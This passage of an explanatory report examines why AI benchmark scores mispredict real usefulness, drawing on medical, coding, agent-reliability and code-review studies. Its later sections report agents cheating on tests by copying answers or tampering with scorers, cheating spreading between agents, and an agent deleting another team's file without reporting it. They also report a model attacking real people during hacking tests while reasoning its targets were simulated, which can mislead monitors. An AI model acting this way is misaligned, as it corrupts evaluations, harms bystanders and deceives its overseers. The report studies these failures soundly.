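First, users often didn't give the models enough information to name the right condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

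Second, users often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one, which made this the larger of the two losses. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

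A doctor would make up for the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one. MMLU's medical questions already include the information that a doctor would have to ask for.

The participants weren't ill, and people in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024. Newer ones score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users would benefit from those gains.

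### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark would have predicted their result, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark for humans, but their scores on a condition were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions, but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

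Next, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either all ten times or never. The simulated patients' results on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of care, and didn't predict at all how often people named a relevant condition.

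Chang and colleagues saw the same weakness in ChatBench, where a simulated user made too few human mistakes. After they trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy on each question and that of real people using GPT-4o rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Simulated users can evidently become more realistic, but this requires data from real users.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are also unreliable stand-ins for people on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent helps with tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. This is a reason to be cautious about HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar, which also use simulated people.

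### Cases where people benefited more

Some people benefit far more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model found the diagnosis and none of the others did.

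Medical students know which symptoms are worth reporting, which may be why they did so much better than the public. But the studies also used different cases. Bean and colleagues used common conditions that people may recognise or can easily look up, so the control group was hard to beat. The two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the users rather than the cases.

Two biology studies show a similar contrast. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, and on several benchmarks beginners with access roughly matched or beat the models alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners did experiments in a physical laboratory. Models helped them grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts, but people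 who used the models more did no better overall. The second paper suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained people, and that its trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve.

The most demanding experiments measure whether patients do better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a model, and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The model caused no apparent harm and may have had a modest benefit. Treatment failed so rarely that even a useful model with high exam scores could have prevented only a few failures.

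### HumanEval scores and programmers' time

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models, all now obsolete, as programming assistants. Its 243 participants, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. They worked either without a model or with one that suggested code or answered questions in a chat window. The models didn't receive the task description unless the participant typed it in.

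Without a model, people spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. GPT-3.5 saved them 78 seconds, CodeLlama 34B saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, while people using the weakest model, CodeLlama 7B, took 10 seconds longer than those without a model. Only the saving from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

People tended to work faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. Among the chat models, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama 7B, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The confidence interval for the 8.3% figure runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so the real benefit could have been much larger.

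Models seemed to save the most time on rearranging data (26.3%), but people took 11.4% longer with a model on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval.

Programmers' preferences wouldn't have predicted time saved any better. They accepted 5% of CodeLlama 34B's automatic suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama 7B's, although only the larger model saved them time.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

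*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 professional developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

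The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they kept. They also knew things about their projects that they had never written down, so the AI couldn't use that knowledge. Becker and colleagues present these explanations as tentative, and say that people working on new or unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI.

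The trial didn't measure how often the models could complete the same 246 tasks alone, so unlike ChatBench, it can't quantify the gap between ability and usefulness. It shows that a developer's own impression of time saved can be badly wrong, which matters when a company has little other evidence.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

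AI had probably become more useful, but the size of the change is uncertain because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks, and one said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

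Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, though it believes only a minority of tasks and developers were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing work using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a speed-up of 20%. The first trial had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting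 to do without AI.

It had also become harder to measure how much time developers spent on each task, because some ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited.

In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* used a design that avoids some of these problems. All participants used AI on the same task, making a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

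So a better model can make a large difference to people's work, at least on this one task. But a program's running time is easy to measure, like a benchmark score. The pilot doesn't show how much Fable 5 would help with work where the goal is vague or the result is hard to check.

### What random assignment can establish

Randomized trials decide by chance who gets a model, so the groups should otherwise be similar, and a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the model. Company figures on how much faster AI users work are weaker evidence, because people who choose to use AI may have been faster anyway.

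The trials are less informative about which property of the models made the difference, because models with different benchmark scores differ in other ways too. In RealHumanEval, for instance, the chat version of CodeLlama 34B took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the other models participants might have been given in 2024. A higher score doesn't by itself make anyone faster, and an experiment with two, three or seven models is too small to establish how well scores predict usefulness across models in general. The medical study also had only ten scenarios, and RealHumanEval had 17 tasks.

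Users may improve with practice, but the evidence is thin. METR saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and in the laboratory trial, people who used models became less confident over several weeks that the models were helping. Most participants in the other studies used the models for an hour or less. People who work with a model every day for a year may learn what to tell it and when to distrust it, although they will probably have switched to a different model by then.

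## Agents run repeatedly and without supervision

People who use a model catch some of its mistakes, as participants in ChatBench did when they rejected wrong answers. When an agent runs unattended, nobody reviews its steps before they take effect. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week and gets 90% of them right. If an employee has to approve each refund, the employee spends some time correcting the 100 mistakes. If the refunds go out automatically, the firm pays for every mistake and may not learn which refunds were wrong until customers complain.

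Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be helpful to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable when it works alone. A firm can't tell from the success rate whether the agent fails on the same kinds of request each week, or how much damage a failure does.

### pass@k and pass^k

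HumanEval's pass@k requires only one success in k attempts. For an unattended job that runs every night, pass^k is more relevant, because it is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit this measure to the 2024 paper on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

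For an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts, the two measures quickly move apart.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 8 | Over 99.99% | 43% |

When c of n attempts pass, researchers can estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If a model passes 3 of 10 attempts, for example, pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%.

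Very different agents can have the same average score on a benchmark. A steady agent might solve 90% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 90% at pass@1, but pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, is 90% for the steady agent and 43% for the erratic one.

Any agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%. Pass^8 is the average of p^8 across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It can't exceed 90% because p^8 is never larger than p. It can't fall below 0.9^8, which is 43%, because p^8 curves upwards as p rises, so uneven success rates can only raise the average.

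An agent that fails the same tasks every time is much easier to manage than one whose failures vary between runs, because a firm can find out which tasks it fails and give them to people. Telling the two apart requires running each task several times, but most agent benchmarks report the accuracy of a single run.

### Mistakes over many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a single long task. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100) if any failure ruins the result. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to succeed on about 99.9% of steps.

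An agent's ability to repair its mistakes can matter as much as how often it makes them. A coding agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail and fix the code two steps later. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those mistakes in time, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

There is good evidence that agents recover from tool failures. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, using faults such as timeouts and error responses, and most models lost little accuracy.

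These faults are easy to notice, however. A timeout produces an error message, but a refund of the wrong amount looks like any other refund. An agent's own checks can miss such mistakes. In FDE-Bench, for example, GPT-6 Astra checked a faulty purchasing plan and found no problem. Even when an agent notices a mistake, it may be unable to undo it, for example if it has already sent an email.

Agents can also spoil a finished task by continuing to work on it. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, on 711 private business workflows. The newer models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents, but at the same effort setting they scored 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points lower on the workflows. They found the right information more often and checked more overall, but then created duplicate records or entered values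 again. On some workflows, GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed. Two-thirds of the failures on those workflows came from extra actions or wrong values.

Toloka counts a task as passed only if the agent leaves the database in exactly the expected state, so an extra record means failure even if no user would mind it. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't check how many of the extra actions would have caused trouble. Still, a firm that upgraded because of the public scores could have ended up with an agent that did worse on the firm's workflows.

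### Four aspects of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures of an agent's reliability, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They drew on methods from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers look beyond a system's average performance. The researchers applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

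The researchers tested the models on GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes to the data format.

One measure of consistency, outcome consistency, is calculated for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Other measures compare the agent's actions and resource use across runs.

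Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as first written and 60% after someone rephrases them without changing their meaning, it scores 60/80, or 0.75.

Predictability concerns whether an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then compared every success with every failure. Discrimination is the share of these pairs in which the success had the higher rating, and random ratings would give 0.5. In the refund example, suppose an employee has time to check 100 of the 1,000 refunds. Checking the 100 with the lowest confidence would catch every mistake if discrimination were perfect, but only about 10 if the ratings were random.

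The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

GPT-4o checks the record of each run for broken rules and rates the severity of each violation, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks, although few firms would consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't obscure rare but severe harm.

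### Whether reliability has improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. A February 2026 draft with 14 models, announced in *New Paper*, reached much the same conclusion. The final version includes newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects a mistake in calculating outcome consistency.

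Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives results on two benchmarks. On the harder one, the model's accuracy is 62.8%, and it scores 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness. On the other, its accuracy is 79.5% and the scores are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.97. The overall reliability score, which averages these three, is 0.79 on the harder benchmark and 0.89 on the other. The high robustness scores raise the average, so it partly hides how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run on the harder benchmark.

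Recent models break fewer rules; on τ-bench, the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund. Recent models, especially Claude models, are also better calibrated, so their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But better calibration hasn't always brought better discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it completes from the ones it fails. Discrimination rose on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and fell for some of the newest models.

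Most leading models handled reworded instructions well on τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible and a slight misreading rarely causes a large error. Several models did much worse on GAIA, perhaps because a different reading of the question can start a different search, and each later step builds on it. Agents that appear robust in a closed test may therefore be less robust on open-ended work.

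The finding about consistency needs care because the formula gives consistent failure a high score. A model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1 for outcome consistency, while one that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04, although most users would prefer the second model. This may help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Since pass^k gives no credit for failure, it is a better guide for a firm that needs the job done every time.

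Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that reliability will follow from ability. They accept that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but argue that models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. A high benchmark score still limits how inconsistent a model can be on the benchmark's own tasks, though not on other work. If a model averages 97% on a set of tasks, as Claude Opus 5 does on SWE-bench Verified, its pass^8 must lie between 78% and 97%. For a model that averages 60%, the range is from below 2% to 60%.

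The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some violations. The settings also suppressed randomness where the models allowed it, so the agents could be less consistent in ordinary use.

### Conduct that a pass mark hides

An agent can do something unacceptable during a task and still pass, because the score depends only on the outcome. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and logged each run in full. They used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for behaviour that the scores would not reveal.

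Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, and copied the answer instead of working it out. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card, which a real customer would consider a serious failure even if the flight was right.

The logs also include cases where caution lowered an agent's accuracy score. On one benchmark, which has instructions not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. For unattended work, a firm might prefer an agent that stops when in doubt, at least where a wrong answer is expensive. The models date from 2025, so these examples are better evidence of what scores can miss than of how today's models behave.

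NIST, the US standards institute, calls copying answers "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task with information that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. An engineer who searches the web and finds a published fix for a bug has done the job well. But nobody has published the answer to a firm's own problem, so a pass that depended on finding a published answer is poor evidence that the agent could solve it.

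Cheating can greatly inflate an agent's score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Examples of cheating included looking up published solutions and reading the answer from the test's own infrastructure. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately. In the strictest version of these instructions, Kouremetis also listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

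Earlier audits of the same kind of test had found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs. The models and methods differed, but part of the gap may come from how thoroughly the auditors searched. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

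### How much cheating varies between models

AI agents cheat at different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

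Gray Swan and Faisal give these rates, among others:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the most capable models and also among those that cheated least, so a firm that chose either for its benchmark scores would have chosen well here too. But high scores don't guarantee less cheating. Claude Opus 5 led SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, yet it cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

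The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar rates is uncertain. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far larger than these margins. The rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat at a particular firm, because that depends on how often the firm's work offers a tempting shortcut.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on this possible conflict of interest. Good results on one of its tests don't guarantee good results on another. For example, Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

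### When agents see each other's work

The formula for pass^k assumes independent attempts, but agents that work together can influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this influence, with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

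Agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Among those that saw one labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

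In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with only 2% of the others. Failures that spread like this come in clusters. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 2% chance of cheating on a given day. If they act independently, two will cheat on a typical day, but if they copy each other, many days could pass without any cheating before a day when half of them cheat. The average might be the same, but the bad day could overwhelm the people who have to fix the damage. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would not detect this clustering.

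### What models say and what they do

MMLU's questions on moral scenarios ask a model whether an action is wrong. The answers help predict an agent's conduct only if the agent acts on them, and an incident in July 2026 gave AISI reason to check whether agents do. During tests of hacking ability, models had taken unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. No real-world harm resulted.

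Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. The conditions were unusual, because the tests allowed internet access and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models were switched off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and compared what the model did as an agent with what it said when asked directly about the same circumstances. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

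The model could answer the question correctly and still take the harmful action, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the failure, and a perfect score on questions about harm would not have ruled it out. A model may also state a milder rule correctly, such as a firm's refund policy, and still break it, though the investigation didn't test this.

Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make agents harder to monitor, because a supervisor who reads it may find a plausible excuse for the behaviour. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that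 AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognise that they are being tested.

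## How passing work fares with expert reviewers and in companies

SWE-bench accepts a code change when its tests pass. In a real project, a maintainer must also agree to merge the change, and other people have to read and extend the code for years. A change can pass every test and still break something untested or add code that nobody wants to maintain. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes to measure how often this happens, and other researchers have tracked such code inside companies.

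### METR's study with project maintainers

In a March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. SWE-bench's tests had passed 265 of the changes, and METR included the other 31 as a check on the tests.

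The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR didn't tell them who had written the change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR removed debugging files the agents had left behind, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

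Reviewers can be strict with human work too, so METR included 47 gold patches, the human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average gold patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned finishing touches.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human developers' patches. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its scaled rate would be 50%. A model with a scaled rate of 100% would match the human developers, but maintainers would still reject about a third of its patches.

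On average, the scaled acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated test score, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Without scaling, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after scaling. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass. Based on the averages, that share is about 42% with scaling and 61% without it.

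The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points, which METR's own margins don't include. The average gap would be large at either end of that range, at about 16 points if maintainers would accept 55% of such patches and about 30 if they would accept 81%.

### Why maintainers rejected the changes

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The most serious group didn't properly fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

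The reasons differed between models, which the test results did not show. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing changes, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. They rejected most of the additional passing changes for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing changes than Opus 4, but its code was better and maintainers accepted more of it. Judging by tests alone would therefore overstate the improvement from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and understate the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had 61 passing changes, about as many as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

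Maintainers' objections to minor details don't explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches reached roughly that level, but the agents' scores still fell by about half.

METR also estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, measured by the time a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

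### How far METR's result extends

The agents had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and submits a better version. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. How much a rejected change matters depends on how a firm uses the agent. A wordy function leads to one more round of comments if a person reviews the agent's work, but goes into the product as it is if the agent runs unattended.

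The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the finding that maintainers would reject about half of passing changes may not hold for models from late 2026. The study is also weak evidence about whether the gap between the automated score and maintainers' acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the margin of error was about 11 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a margin of about 24. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

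The gap appeared in all three projects: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation may come from personal taste.

Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised some gold patches from years earlier. If recognising them made the maintainers more lenient, the 68% is too high and the scaled rates for the models are too low. METR suggests the gap makes its 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced developers down slightly less surprising.

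### Good fixes that the tests rejected

METR assumes in its main analysis that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues. They found only one issue (3.7%) for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, and the faulty ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR found one issue in a sample of only 27, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 19%, a range that includes 16%.

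OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers looked for correct solutions that the tests *had* rejected. If an agent gets the fix wrong on a task with unfair tests, OpenAI would count the task as faulty, but METR would not count a wrongful rejection.

Treating every failure as a bad fix was more reasonable for the models METR studied than it would be for much stronger ones, because unfair tests account for a larger share of a stronger model's failures. If 80 of 500 tasks have tests that no agent can pass, an agent that solves half of the other 420 has 290 failures, 28% of them due to unfair tests. An agent that solves 95% of the other 420 has only 101 failures, 79% of them due to unfair tests.

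### How FrontierCode grades a change

Asking maintainers to review every change is slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that builds the maintainers' standards into the marking instead. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also receives the project's general rules on testing and style.

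| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Tests of the program's behaviour |
| Does it break anything or violate formatting rules? | The project's own build, test and style commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | They must fail on the original code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change |
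| Is the code well written? | A language model compares it with a written criterion |

For open-ended tasks, a language model can also adapt the tests to the agent's solution, for example by replacing a function name. This addresses the fault in pylint-4551, whose tests required a name that the issue didn't mention.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets. Suppose one change meets every blocker but misses style criteria worth 20% of the marks, and another is excellent but fails one blocker. They score 80% and 0%, so the average is 40%, even though one of the two could be merged. The average score can't exceed the share of changes that meet every blocker, so if a model scores 45%, at least 45% of its changes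 meet every blocker.

One task shows what ordinary tests can miss. In it, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For a warning that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. This counts as a blocker under the task's criteria.

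### Current FrontierCode scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements an agent can infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the program and a related part has the same fault, the agent should fix both.

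| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The harder version also separates the models more clearly. The first and last in the table are 10 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 on version 2.0.

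These scores are hard to interpret for an ordinary project. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of human patches, but Lu and colleagues give no such figure for human contributors. FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects themselves, so it might fail some code that real maintainers accepted. In 80% of version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that the original had missed.

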